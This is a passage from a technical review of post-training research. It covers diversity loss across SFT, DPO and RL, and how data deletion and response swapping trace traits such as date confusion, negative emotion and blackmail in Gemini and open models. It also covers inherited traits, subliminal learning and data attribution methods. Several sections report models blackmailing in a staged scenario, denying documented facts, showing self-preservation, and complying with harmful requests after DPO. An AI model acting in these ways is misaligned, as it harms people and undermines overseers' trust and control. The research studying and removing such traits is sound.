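The same kind of dependence may occur in a full-scale recipe. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied how varied Olmo 3 7B's answers are at each training stage. For each prompt in 15 tasks, they sampled 16 answers, converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the average distance between these lists. The table gives changes as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

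| Branch | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |

DPO removed about 37% of the diversity remaining after SFT in the Instruct branch but only about 11% in the Think branch, so someone who studied only Think would conclude that DPO hardly affects diversity. Think had less diversity left after SFT, but that doesn't fully explain the difference, because the percentages are relative to what remained. The RL-Zero models, which skip SFT and DPO, kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average.

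This is not a randomized comparison. Instruct's SFT starts from the Think SFT checkpoint, so its −38 is the combined result of two rounds of SFT. The second round alone raised diversity from 38% to 62% of the base level. Its effect is therefore −38 compared with the base model, but +24 compared with the Think SFT checkpoint. The two branches also use different DPO data. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the DPO gap mainly to the state of each model after SFT, but the released checkpoints can't separate this from the effect of the data. Running DPO on the same data from both SFT checkpoints would be a better test.

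To test whether writing out its reasoning makes Think's answers less diverse, the researchers inserted an empty reasoning section at the start of each response, which made the Think models answer directly. Accuracy fell by 18% on GSM8K and 32% on geometry problems, but the diversity of the final answers hardly changed on most tasks, though stories became slightly more varied. The loss of diversity therefore seems to be in the weights rather than a result of generating the reasoning. Training on reasoning traces could still have caused it.

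Some of the lost diversity consisted of wrong answers. When the researchers compared only correct answers, less than 10% of the drop remained on one coding test, but 83% remained on IFEval. The loss is more worrying on contested questions without a correct answer. On PRISM, a dataset of such conversations, diversity fell by 78% in the branch that includes Think's SFT stage. The measure can't show whether any viewpoints disappeared or which ones.

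### SFT scores and results after RL

Diversity matters for the next stage because GRPO needs a mix of successes and failures on each problem. Suppose two models each get 50% on a mathematics test. One always solves the same half of the problems and fails the rest, so GRPO gets no signal from it. The other solves every problem half the time, which gives a useful signal on almost all of them. A benchmark that scores one attempt at a time can't distinguish the two models.

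Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* to test how well SFT scores predict results after RL. They varied the SFT examples and the number of passes through them, then ran GRPO and averaged scores over seven mathematics benchmarks. For Llama 3 8B, the SFT score explained only 43% of the variation in the final score.

The mismatch between scores before and after RL was often systematic. With Mistral NeMo 12B, SFT scores kept rising for up to four passes through the data, but scores after RL stopped improving after two. Training on the shortest examples raised SFT scores faster than training on a random selection, but led to lower scores after RL. With Qwen3 4B, repeated SFT greatly improved the score before RL but lowered the score after it. A team that picked the SFT checkpoint with the highest benchmark score would sometimes have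 chosen a worse starting point for RL.

Pass@64, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 64 attempts, was a better predictor. In the example above, the first model's pass@64 is 50% and the second model's is almost 100%. Kang and colleagues varied the amount of SFT and the number of training passes. On Llama, the rank correlation with the final score was 0.95 for pass@64 and 0.75 for the ordinary SFT score. On Mistral, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.78. Loss on held-out SFT examples also predicted the final ranking well, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.90.

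These experiments covered only mathematics, and the Llama and Mistral models were already assistants before the extra SFT. Each recipe's reported result is also the best of at least four RL runs, so recipes with noisier RL may look better than they are on average. Even so, the results show that a stage can raise the model's score while making the next stage less effective.

### A pipeline built from scratch

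In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained models with 100 million weights entirely on program-generated arithmetic word problems, to control everything the models learned before RL. They could set the number of operations in each problem and place the same calculation in different settings, such as a zoo or a school. They counted an answer as correct only if the intermediate steps were also right.

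In one experiment, researchers pretrained a model on problems with 2 to 10 operations, then varied the difficulty of the RL problems. On problems within the pretraining range, RL made a correct first attempt more likely but didn't increase the share of problems solved within 128 attempts. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond that range, did increase this share on harder problems. RL on problems far beyond the range gave the model too few successes to learn from. Whether RL appears to teach new abilities or only make existing ones more reliable therefore depends on how hard its problems are compared with those in pretraining.

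Another experiment kept RL fixed and changed the pretraining data. Half of the RL problems used a setting that pretraining covered only with easy two-operation problems, if at all. When these easy problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, RL failed to teach the model to solve harder problems in that setting. At 1%, the model learned to solve even problems with 20 operations. Ablating the same RL stage would therefore make it look either useless or essential for the harder problems, depending on a small difference in pretraining.

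Unlike the differences between Lu and colleagues' branches, this one would probably show up before RL if a researcher tested the models on easy problems in the new setting. The 1% figure is specific to these small models and artificial problems, so it isn't a rule for how much data a large model needs.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue also compared ways of dividing a fixed computing budget between midtraining and RL. Combining the two beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Spending a fifth of the budget on RL gave the best first-attempt accuracy on problems just beyond the pretraining range, while a larger share worked better on the hardest ones. The apparent value of midtraining therefore depends on both the RL budget and how hard the test problems are.

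### Carrying an ablation result to another pipeline

Some conclusions hold across pipelines better than others. In the final-window experiment, DPO lowered average refusal in both main branches and in a second model family, Pythia, but the size of the drop varied from 10.5 to 32.2 points. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, the direction of the effect also changed. More SFT data improved Mistral's results after RL but left Qwen's about the same, and more passes through the data made Qwen's worse. A team that tested SFT on Mistral and applied the conclusion to Qwen could use computing power on a stage that lowered Qwen's final score.

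An ablation result is therefore more useful when reported with its starting checkpoint, as in "this DPO data, at these settings, lowered refusal by 24 points from this checkpoint." The effect may not be the same from a different checkpoint, even one with similar benchmark scores. To judge whether it would be, a team would also want to know what the other model was last trained on, how varied its answers are, and how many problems it can solve given repeated attempts.

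The most direct check is to run the stage from a second checkpoint that resembles the one in the new pipeline. If the stage comes last and the checkpoint already exists, this requires one extra run of the stage per seed. Measuring the interaction requires scoring both checkpoints before and after the stage, which gives four scores.

Noise makes small interactions hard to detect. If all four scores come from independent training runs with equal noise, detecting an interaction of a given size takes twice as many runs per arm as detecting a simple effect of that size, and there are four arms instead of two. With the seed noise of Tülu 3's 70B runs, detecting a one-point interaction would take about 56 runs per arm. Lu and colleagues needed only three seeds because their interaction was 8.2 points, with a standard deviation of 0.9. Teams can realistically look for interactions of that size, but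 if they find none, they may still have missed a smaller one.

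## Does swapping training data reveal more than deleting it?

When a trait appears during a stage, a natural next experiment is a smaller ablation that deletes the training examples showing the trait and retrains the model. This often fails to remove the trait, even when the stage as a whole clearly matters. Several experiments from 2026 suggest that replacing the examples works much better, and they help explain what a failed deletion means.

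### When deletion does nothing

Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), tried deletion on Olmo 3. They took the 7B model after midtraining and ran a small version of SFT on a 1% sample of the Think data, about 25,000 examples. They chose seven behaviors, including bold formatting, a liberal lean, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. For each behavior, they scored every example by how much it seemed likely to contribute, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained. As a control, they removed the same number of examples at random.

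Only refusal clearly fell more than it did with random deletion. It is especially surprising that removing the top 10% of examples didn't make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less, since only about 0.2% of the examples contain "valid" along with a word like "feelings".

The scoring methods do work when the harmful examples form a distinct set. In a test mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations, the team removed the 6,000 examples that a judge model scored highest. This removed 5,837 of the harmful examples and lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 18.7% to 0%. Removing 6,000 examples at random lowered it only to 13.9%.

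Most of the other behaviors may have no such set. When Rosser and Lee trained on coding problems alone, the model still showed most of the behaviors, including the liberal lean, but it refused no more than before. Their best guess is that midtraining had already given the model an assistant character with these habits, and that almost any assistant data brings it out, as the persona selection model would predict. But part of the measured change may just be the model staying on task. It gave usable assistant answers 14.5% of the time before this training and 49% afterwards, compared with 98% for the released SFT model.

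If any few thousand examples are enough to produce a behavior, deleting some examples won't remove it as long as a few thousand remain. Deletion can therefore miss the effect of the examples it removes, as it can with the interchangeable stages described earlier.

### Exchanging parts between two pipelines

In *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026), Google DeepMind's interpretability team proposes an alternative called post-training diffing. The team had already found that Gemini models post-trained only with SFT scored about the same as the production models on safety tests, so it wanted to know which part of SFT a trait comes from.

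The method needs two pipelines, one whose finished model shows the trait and one whose model doesn't. The team used Gemini 3 Flash and Olmo 3. Each pipeline has a pretrained model, a set of SFT prompts and a set of responses to them. Let $t(\text{model}, \text{prompts}, \text{responses})$ be the strength of the trait after training, with G for Gemini and O for Olmo. The team moves from one pipeline to the other by exchanging one part at a time:

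$$t(G,G,G) \;\rightarrow\; t(G,O,G) \;\rightarrow\; t(G,O,O) \;\rightarrow\; t(O,O,O)$$

The two runs in the middle are the informative ones.

| Pretrained Gemini, trained on | If the trait stays | If the trait disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo prompts, Olmo responses | It comes from pretraining, or both datasets leave the behavior open and the model falls back on pretraining | Gemini's prompts or responses matter |
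| Olmo prompts, Gemini responses | Gemini's prompts are not needed | Gemini's prompts may matter, but there are other explanations |

The other explanations arise because the second run uses a finished Gemini model's answers to Olmo's prompts instead of Gemini's original SFT responses. Those answers may differ from the original training data. The trait may also come from responses to a kind of prompt that only Gemini's dataset contains.

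If the trait stays with Gemini's responses and disappears with Olmo's, the responses must be the cause, because the two runs share the same pretrained model and the same prompts. (The post gives this rule with the two runs reversed, but its explanation and results follow the version here.)

The three steps add up to the whole difference between the pipelines, but their sizes can depend on the order of the exchanges, as with the incremental effects of stages. The team didn't train on Gemini's own prompts with Olmo's responses, so it can't say whether the responses would matter as much with those prompts.

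### Three traits in Gemini

The team studied negative emotion, date confusion and blackmail. To measure negative emotion, it repeatedly told the model that its answers were wrong, and a grading model rated the emotion in the replies from 0 to 10. To measure date confusion, which means doubting that the year is really 2026, it asked the model to summarize 800 documents dated that year. It tested for blackmail with a modified version of Anthropic's staged scenario.

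The researchers then trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's SFT data, with four sets of responses. One set was Olmo's own. Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, wrote the others.

Date confusion and blackmail persisted when the student trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses but not when it trained on Olmo's, so the responses seem to be the main cause of both. With the other models' responses, the student's scores also moved toward those of its teacher, the model that wrote the responses. But students showed less date confusion than their teachers and more blackmail.

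Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the prompts changed, and the choice of teacher made little difference. This points to Gemini's own SFT data, but the team didn't determine whether the prompts leave the behavior unconstrained or whether some of the responses train the model to express frustration. The pretrained model seems to matter too, since Olmo scored significantly lower than Gemini when both were trained on Olmo's data.

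### Replacing 734 responses

To narrow down the cause, the team mixed the two sets of responses. When it chose at random which prompts got Gemini's responses, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share. The blackmail results were noisier, and blackmail appeared with fewer Gemini responses.

The team then chose prompts by topic. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, Gemini's or Olmo's response mentioned a date. The table shows how treating those prompts differently from the other 9,266 affected date confusion.

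| Responses to the 734 date prompts | Responses to the rest | Date confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Present |
| Deleted | Olmo's | Absent |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | Absent |
| Deleted | Gemini's | Present |

Swapping the responses to the 540 prompts where either response involved role-play had the same effect on blackmail. Swapping the responses to about 5% to 7% of the prompts turned each trait on or off, but deleting those prompts from either full set had almost no effect.

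The results in the table may differ because deleting and swapping give the model different evidence about how to respond to prompts that mention a date. If the team deletes the date prompts, the model has no direct examples to learn from, so it has to generalize from the other 9,266 responses. When those all come from Gemini, it behaves like Gemini. If the team swaps the responses instead, the model gets 734 direct examples of a different reaction to dates. The team isn't sure how the model picks up the trait from the remaining responses. It may infer a whole character from them, or they may contain milder versions of the trait that the filter misses.

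The effect of the swap can be split into a deletion and an addition. With Gemini's responses everywhere else, let the subscript show what the model trains on for the date prompts:

$$t_{\text{Gemini}} - t_{\text{Olmo}} = (t_{\text{Gemini}} - t_{\text{deleted}}) + (t_{\text{deleted}} - t_{\text{Olmo}})$$

The first difference is close to zero, so nearly all of the effect comes from adding Olmo's responses. The trait survives without Gemini's responses to the date prompts, so those responses aren't necessary in this mixture. Google DeepMind calls the prompts both sufficient and necessary for the trait, but "necessary" is misleading. The swap shows that 734 contrary examples are enough to suppress the trait.

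When all the other responses come from Olmo, the same 734 Gemini responses do cause date confusion, and deleting them removes the confusion. The effect of deleting a set of examples therefore depends on the rest of the data, just as the effect of removing a stage depends on the other stages. A team learns most by running all three versions: one with the original responses, one with replacements and one with the prompts deleted.

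The researchers compare their method to activation patching, a technique for studying a model's internals. To test whether a component matters, a researcher can set its activity to zero or replace it with its activity on another prompt. Researchers who have written about patching recommend replacement, partly because zero may be a value the component never takes in normal use. Similarly, deleting most of a dataset leaves a small, unusual one that the model may overfit. Replacing responses avoids this because it keeps the number and mix of prompts the same.

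The role-play result is harder to interpret than the date result. The team thinks Gemini blackmails because it tends to play along with a dramatic scenario. But almost every subset the team tested affected blackmail. One subset was the 89 prompts from the WildGuardMix safety data where at least one of the two models refused. These make up less than 1% of the data, yet using Gemini's responses for them alone increased blackmail. Role-play may therefore be only one of many causes of the behavior.

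### The same pattern in open models

Conmy (2026), in *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits*, repeated part of this work with open-weight models. He used Gemma 4 31B, which blackmails almost every time in his version of the scenario, to answer 20,000 prompts drawn from Olmo's SFT distribution. He then trained Nemotron 3 Super, another company's assistant, on the answers.

| Nemotron's training data | Blackmail rate |
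|---|---|
| No added training | 4.7% |
| All of Gemma's responses | 25.8% |
| The 844 role-play prompts deleted | 26.2% |
| The role-play prompts answered by Qwen3.5-9B | 8.7% |

Again, deleting the role-play prompts had no effect, but replacing the answers to them removed most of the increase. The 25.8% is an average over three training seeds that ranged from 21% to 31%, so 8.7% is well below that range. The transfer also depends on the student model. Qwen3.5-9B-Base blackmailed at most 1% of the time when Conmy trained it on Gemma's responses.

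In another experiment, Conmy trained Llama 3.2 3B on responses from Qwen3.5-9B, which often denies documented facts about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests. Only 4 of the 20,000 examples touched on sensitive Chinese subjects. After he removed them, Llama still denied about 35% of the facts, compared with about 1% before training. He then added 660 prompts about China to the original data. Llama denied 48% of the facts when trained with Qwen's answers to these prompts, but about 5% with answers from a more honest model, so direct examples of the right behavior worked even though there was almost nothing to delete.

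Negative emotion also survived filtering. Conmy trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base on responses from Gemma 3 27B after removing all 1,011 responses with a trace of negative emotion. The student's average score for negative emotion was 0.68 out of 10. Filtering with several judging passes removed nearly twice as many responses but lowered the score only to 0.63. A student trained on Llama's responses scored lower than either, so the teacher mattered here, unlike in the Gemini experiment. Gemini's pretraining may already make the trait likely enough to mask the teacher's influence.

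Conmy also tested whether the student was negative because it identified as Gemma and imitated the behavior Gemma is known for. He removed every response that mentioned Google or its models. The student stopped identifying as Gemma but remained just as negative.

One result from Rosser and Lee doesn't fit this account of replacement. They removed the bold markers from their training data but kept every example, and their model used bold just as often afterwards. This was a single informal test, but if the result holds up, even direct contrary examples sometimes fail to change a model's behavior.

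### Traits inherited from earlier models

These experiments make it hard to separate the effects of SFT from those of RL. Gemini 3.1 Pro had already been through RL when it wrote the responses used to train Gemini 3 Flash, so SFT on those responses can pass on behaviors that Gemini 3.1 Pro learned in RL. Google DeepMind considers this useful, because once RL has produced a desired behavior in one model, SFT can transfer it to later models more easily.

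Stage ablations are harder to interpret when another model wrote the training data. Suppose an earlier model learned honesty through RL and then wrote the SFT data for a company's newest model. The company could remove RL from the new pipeline and find the model just as honest as before, even though RL was the source of that honesty, because the experiment removed only the most recent round of RL. Olmo 3 has the same problem with other companies' models, since QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 both went through RL before they wrote most of its SFT responses.

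The Gemini experiment doesn't show how Gemini 3.1 Pro got its date confusion or its tendency to blackmail. They may have come from RL or from the responses in its own SFT data.

Anthropic's *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes a better-known form of inheritance. A teacher with some trait, such as a favorite animal, writes number sequences or code, and the researchers filter out any reference to the trait. A student trained on this data still picks up the trait if it starts from the same initial model as the teacher. Subliminal learning probably doesn't explain the Gemini result, since Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro have different initial weights. Conmy's teachers and students also come from different model families.

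*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) extends the subliminal setup to ten generations, with each model learning from the filtered outputs of the one before. This design adds another difficulty with deletion, because the filter also determines how much data the next model gets. In one lineage, the teacher mostly answered with text instead of numbers, so few examples passed the filter. If the next model doesn't pick up a trait in such a case, the small dataset may be the reason.

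### How far the swap results go

Post-training diffing can't reveal a trait that both pipelines share, so its results depend on the pipeline chosen for comparison. Swapping in Olmo's responses removed date confusion because those responses don't show it. If the team had used responses from a model with the same confusion, the swap would have changed little, and the team might have wrongly blamed pretraining.

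Olmo's good score on blackmail probably reflects a lack of ability, because after SFT the possibility of blackmailing anyone almost never appears in its written reasoning. This undermines any conclusion about blackmail from the last step of the exchange, where Olmo's pretrained model replaces Gemini's. It matters less for the conclusion about responses, because both models in that comparison start from Gemini.

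A subset could also have appeared to matter by chance, because the team tried five, most of them guesses, with up to four training runs each. Conmy's replication makes the role-play result more convincing, since he tested a subset the team had already identified.

Date confusion has no such support outside Google. Conmy tested eight Gemma and Gemini 2.5 models on 64 documents each and found no cases. But he also found none in three newer Gemini Flash models, so his test may have been too weak to detect the trait. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post ran a quick comparison and found disbelief about dates in two Gemma models, though not much more than in a Qwen model. The main experiment was reported informally and used one student model and 10,000 examples, far fewer than a production SFT dataset contains.

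### Responses from another model can damage ability

A swap also changes more than the trait, because a student trained on another model's writing may become worse at reasoning. De la Fuente and Conmy tested this by keeping the content of the training data nearly the same and varying which model wrote the final version. GPT-4.1 wrote responses that showed concern for animals or an interest in self-preservation. Either GPT-4.1 or the student, Qwen3.5-4B, then rewrote them to make the reasons more explicit.

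The student scored about 73% on GPQA, the difficult science test, before this training. After training on its own rewrites, it scored 67.2% for the animal data and 68.9% for the self-preservation data. With rewrites by GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5, it scored between 57% and 60%. Rewrites by Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model from the student's own family, lowered the score about as little as the student's own did. The drop seems to depend on how much the writing differs from the student's own, not on how capable the writer is. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, showed no clear difference.

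GPT-4.1's rewrites also taught both traits more strongly than the student's own rewrites did. Swapping the model that writes the rewrites may therefore change both the strength of a trait and the student's ability.

In *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?* (Prasanna, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the researchers trained several assistants on other models' answers to ordinary chat requests. Scores on tests that need long reasoning often fell, even when the answers came from a stronger model, while scores on tests with short answers mostly held up. The researchers think an assistant trained this way adopts an unfamiliar style of reasoning that it uses badly. A little training on the assistant's own earlier answers usually reversed most of the loss, which suggests that the ability was still there.

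Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal reach a related conclusion in *RL's Razor*, that forgetting depends on how far fine-tuning shifts a model's output probabilities on the new task. But a large shift in style is not always harmful. When Prasanna and colleagues trained models on the models' own answers written in pirate speech, reasoning scores barely fell.

De la Fuente and Conmy used the same idea as a remedy. They trained Qwen3-32B on 9,963 responses in which Claude applied a philosophy of impermanence. This is the training described earlier that reduces self-interested misconduct. In some runs, they mixed 2,956 answers to generic requests into the training data from the start.

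| Training data | GPQA |
|---|---|
| None | about 70% |
| Claude's responses only | 48.0% |
| With generic answers by Qwen3-32B itself | 68.7% |
| With generic answers by Claude Sonnet | 38.9% |

Misconduct stayed low in all three trained versions, so the model's own answers preserved its ability without undoing the alignment training. The Sonnet version shows that the benefit doesn't come from the generic requests themselves, though it is a single run, while the 68.7% is an average over three seeds.

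Part of the accuracy loss comes from questions the model didn't finish answering. In a version of the experiment that trained all of the model's weights, the model trained only on Claude's responses scored 50.5% and gave a final answer to about 71% of the questions, compared with about 98% for the original model. Both models got about 71% of their answered questions right, but the trained model tended to finish the easier ones, and the original model did better on those. The trained model therefore also lost accuracy on the questions it finished, and a longer response limit didn't recover that loss.

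This matters for the Gemini experiment because Olmo's responses are unlike Gemini's own. Training on them could have lowered the blackmail rate just by making the model worse at following a complicated scenario. Google DeepMind checked how often each model noticed the chance to blackmail. Gemini trained on Olmo's responses noticed it slightly less often than the other versions, but it still had the lowest blackmail rate when it did notice. So lost ability probably explains only a small part of the drop.

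## Can data attribution or model internals trace a behavior to a stage?

Swapping responses between pipelines can reveal which data matters, but testing each new hypothesis takes another training run. Several methods are meant to test many hypotheses using a single run or checkpoints that developers have already saved. Training data attribution estimates how much each example contributed to a behavior. Model diffing compares a model's internals before and after a stage. The validity of both methods depends on whether their results match what happens when someone retrains the model.

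### A retrained control

The ideal comparison is between two models whose training differs only in the treatment, which could be a document, a dataset or a whole stage. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, came unusually close to this with OLMo 2 1B. They repeated the model's official midtraining stage of 50 billion tokens from the same starting checkpoint, with the same data in the same order, but replaced about 0.2% of the text chunks with new documents. The control was the Allen Institute's released run with the same seed.

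The documents came in 7,814 pairs, nearly all real text, matched on source, length and difficulty. A coin flip determined which document in each pair went into training. Both models then went through the same SFT, DPO and two rounds of RL, with the same data, order and seeds. The researchers post-trained the control themselves because the institute's published assistant might have differed from their model in other ways.

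They measured a document's gain, which is how much more likely the treated model finds it than the control does:

$$\tau(d) = L_{\text{treat}}(d) - L_{\text{control}}(d)$$

Here $L$ is the average log-probability per token. The effect of training on a document is its gain minus the gain of its held-out partner. Over 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents, the average effect was 0.0221, so seeing a document once made its tokens about 2% more likely on average. After post-training, 89% of the effect remained.

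Scientific papers that the researchers never inserted also gained 0.042, probably because the treated model had trained on similar papers. This general shift is larger than the 0.023 effect of inserting a particular paper. Without the held-out partners, comparing the two models would have credited each inserted paper with both.

An experiment on values would need more training runs than this one, in which every pair of documents is a separate observation and one treated run provides thousands. A model's tendency to refuse or to blackmail is a single outcome per run, so a team would have to repeat both versions with several seeds.

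### Detecting data is different from tracing a behavior

Banaei and colleagues mainly studied whether anyone can tell that a model was trained on a given document, and found that this is mostly not possible for single documents. Even with the exact control for comparison, their main method identified only 3.8% of the inserted documents while wrongly flagging 1% of the others.

Detection is also hard for post-training data. Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026), in *WildTrace*, put Olmo 3 7B through their own SFT, DPO and RL, and held back some examples from each stage. They then tested 12 methods for telling the training examples from the held-back ones. The best had an average AUC of 0.529. (AUC is the chance that a method ranks a random training example above a random held-back one, so guessing gives 0.5.)

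Even a perfect detector would not trace a behavior to its cause. It might prove that a model saw thousands of refusals during DPO, but the model might refuse just as often without them because of what it learned in SFT. Failing to detect the data doesn't rule out an effect either. In the OLMo 2 experiment, the average effect was clear even though the researchers could rarely identify individual documents.

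### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a behavior would change if one example were missing from training. Let $\ell_i(\theta)$ be the loss on example $i$ for a model with weights $\theta$. Training minimizes the average loss over $N$ examples:

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i(\theta)$$

At the minimum, $\theta^*$, the slope of $J$ is zero. Without example $m$, the slope there is no longer zero, because the other examples had been balancing its pull. The weights therefore move until the slope is zero again. How far they move depends on the curvature $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of $J$. In a steep valley a short step is enough, while a flat one takes a long step:

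$$\Delta\theta \approx \frac{1}{N} H^{-1} \nabla \ell_m(\theta^*)$$

Finally, let $f(\theta)$ be a measure of the behavior, such as the log-probability of a refusal. Its gradient converts the shift in the weights into a change in behavior:

$$\Delta f \approx \frac{1}{N}\, \nabla f(\theta^*)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \ell_m(\theta^*)$$

For example, if a model's only weight, $\theta$, is fitted to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 by minimizing half the squared error, its best value is their average, 4. The gradient for the number 10 is $4 - 10 = -6$, and the curvature is 1 per example, or 4 in total. The formula therefore predicts that removing the 10 lowers $\theta$ by $6/4 = 1.5$. The average of the other three numbers is 2, so $\theta$ actually falls by 2. The prediction is too small because the formula still uses the curvature of all four examples after one is removed. With a thousand examples,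 the error would be about 0.1% of the true change.

A staged pipeline breaks the assumptions behind the formula. SFT, DPO and RL each have their own objective, so there is no single $J$ to minimize. The formula also assumes that training has converged, but the later stages move the weights away from where SFT left them. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out that pooling the data from two stages means assuming that the final weights are optimal for both, even if the model has forgotten some of the first. The formula is also meant for small changes, but a stage ablation removes every example in the stage.

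### Following the whole training run

Unrolling methods do not assume that training has converged, and they follow an example's effect through every later update. In ordinary gradient descent, each later step $t$ multiplies the effect on the weights by $I - \eta_t H_t$, where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate and $H_t$ the curvature at that step. Exact unrolling requires the weights from every step, but Bae and colleagues' method, SOURCE, needs only a few checkpoints because it divides the run into segments and uses the average curvature in each.

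The segments can be the stages of a pipeline. If a later stage has $K$ steps, the share of an earlier effect that survives it in a direction with curvature $\sigma$ is about

$$e^{-\eta K \sigma}$$

If $\eta K\sigma$ is 3, 5% of the effect survives, compared with 90% if it is 0.1. A later stage therefore erases more of the earlier learning where its own loss is steeper.

Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE on staged training by training image classifiers first on digits rotated by four different angles and then on digits rotated by a fifth angle. They asked how the first-stage data affected the final model's classification of digits at the fifth angle. SOURCE predicted the results of retraining better than the other methods they tried. But the largest model they tested it on had only 120 million weights, and none of the tests involved preference optimization or RL.

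Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, calculate the derivative through the whole run exactly. They give each example a weight $w_m$, normally 1, and predict the result of removing a set $S$ of examples as

$$f_{\text{without } S} \approx f_{\text{full}} - \sum_{m \in S} \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_m}$$

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2B on instruction data, then removed random 1% subsets and retrained. The attribution method's predicted losses had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the actual losses, while existing methods did no better than guessing. The predictions became less accurate as the researchers removed more of the data, up to 20%.

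Each behavior requires its own calculation, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, although *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explores how to handle many behaviors at once. The training procedure must also respond smoothly to small changes in the weights given to training examples, and many standard procedures don't.

Exact attribution can fail on long runs. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on web text and arithmetic. Over a full run of 30,518 steps, the numbers in the calculation grew so large that 44.7% of the scores overflowed. A fix kept the scores finite, but their correlation with the results of retraining was only about 0.2. Over windows of 100 steps in a larger model, the correlation was between 0.86 and 0.99. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) also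 identifies run length and learning rate as main sources of error in related methods. So far, exact attribution can show which examples mattered in a short stretch of training, but it can't reliably connect an early stage to the end of a long pipeline.

Lee and colleagues also scored the same blocks of text in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimizers. The rankings barely correlated between runs (0.09 at most), so a list of the most influential examples may be specific to one run rather than typical of the training recipe. Patterns across data types, such as worked examples or web text, did repeat.

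### Regression on retrained subsets

Another approach avoids gradients altogether. *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) trained image classifiers on many random subsets of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. A regression then predicted a model's output from the examples in its training set:

$$f(S) \approx b + \sum_{m \in S} c_m$$

On new subsets, the predictions almost perfectly matched the average output of 100 models trained on each subset. The researchers chose the subsets at random and retrained on each, so this is a randomized experiment, and each coefficient $c_m$ estimates an average causal effect. But the method takes far too many training runs to use on the individual training examples of a large language model.

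By contrast, three stages have only eight subsets. In the earlier worked example with invented pipeline scores, the regression's coefficients equal the stages' Banzhaf values. The regression predicts a score of 80.5 for the full pipeline, compared with its actual score of 72, because it adds the stages' effects without a term for their overlap.

### Adding up example scores by stage

Once every example has a score, it is tempting to add them up for each stage and say, for instance, that SFT produced three quarters of a behavior. Redundancy makes such sums unreliable. Two near-identical examples can both look influential even though either would do. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a correction. If removing groups $A$ and $B$ would shift the weights by $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$, then

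$$\text{effect}(A \cup B) \approx \text{effect}(A) + \text{effect}(B) + \delta_A^{\top} H_f\, \delta_B$$

where $H_f$ is the curvature of the behavior measure. They tested the idea by choosing 5% of about 270,000 instruction examples and fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on them. Choosing the examples with the best individual scores gave an average of 57.3 over seven tasks, worse than the 63.0 from a random choice. Including the interactions raised it to 66.9.

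The correction still treats the two shifts as independent. In a pipeline, removing SFT also changes how DPO updates the weights, so the sum would not account for this path dependence.

Positive and negative scores can also cancel. In the arithmetic experiment by Lee and colleagues, the scores of the worked examples averaged close to zero, because many of them helped over a short window and many others hurt. But when the researchers removed all the worked examples from a longer stretch of training, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 after they removed the same amount of random data. A sum near zero would have suggested that this data hardly mattered. (The worked examples had the same format as the test, so part of the effect may be formatting.)

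### Attribution on real post-training data

The most convincing use of attribution on a preference stage comes from the interpretability company Goodfire. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Xiao and Aranguri studied a side effect of DPO in OLMo 2 7B. After DPO, the model complied with some harmful requests it had refused after SFT when the request included a formatting instruction such as a word limit.

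For prompts like these, they fed the DPO model's answer and the SFT model's answer through the SFT model and took the difference in its average internal activity. They averaged this difference over 150 prompts to get one direction for the behavior. They then calculated the same difference for the chosen and rejected responses in each of the 378,000 preference pairs and ranked the pairs by how closely they matched that direction. In the top-ranked pairs, the chosen response complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused.

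So far this is only a correlation. To test it, the researchers edited the data and repeated DPO from the same SFT checkpoint.

| Change to the preference data | Fall in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap chosen and rejected in those pairs | 78% |
| Leave out the 4 worst of the 20 models that wrote responses | 84% |

This is good evidence that particular DPO data caused the side effect. Ranking the pairs cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for a language model judge. Removing 30,000 pairs worked best when the $30 method ranked them. Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging* reports a similar loss of robustness from DPO on the preference data for Olmo 3 and Tülu 3. The same approach can find changes that nobody would think to test for. For example, Ai2, the institute behind Olmo, describes one cluster of preference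 data that made the model more willing to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

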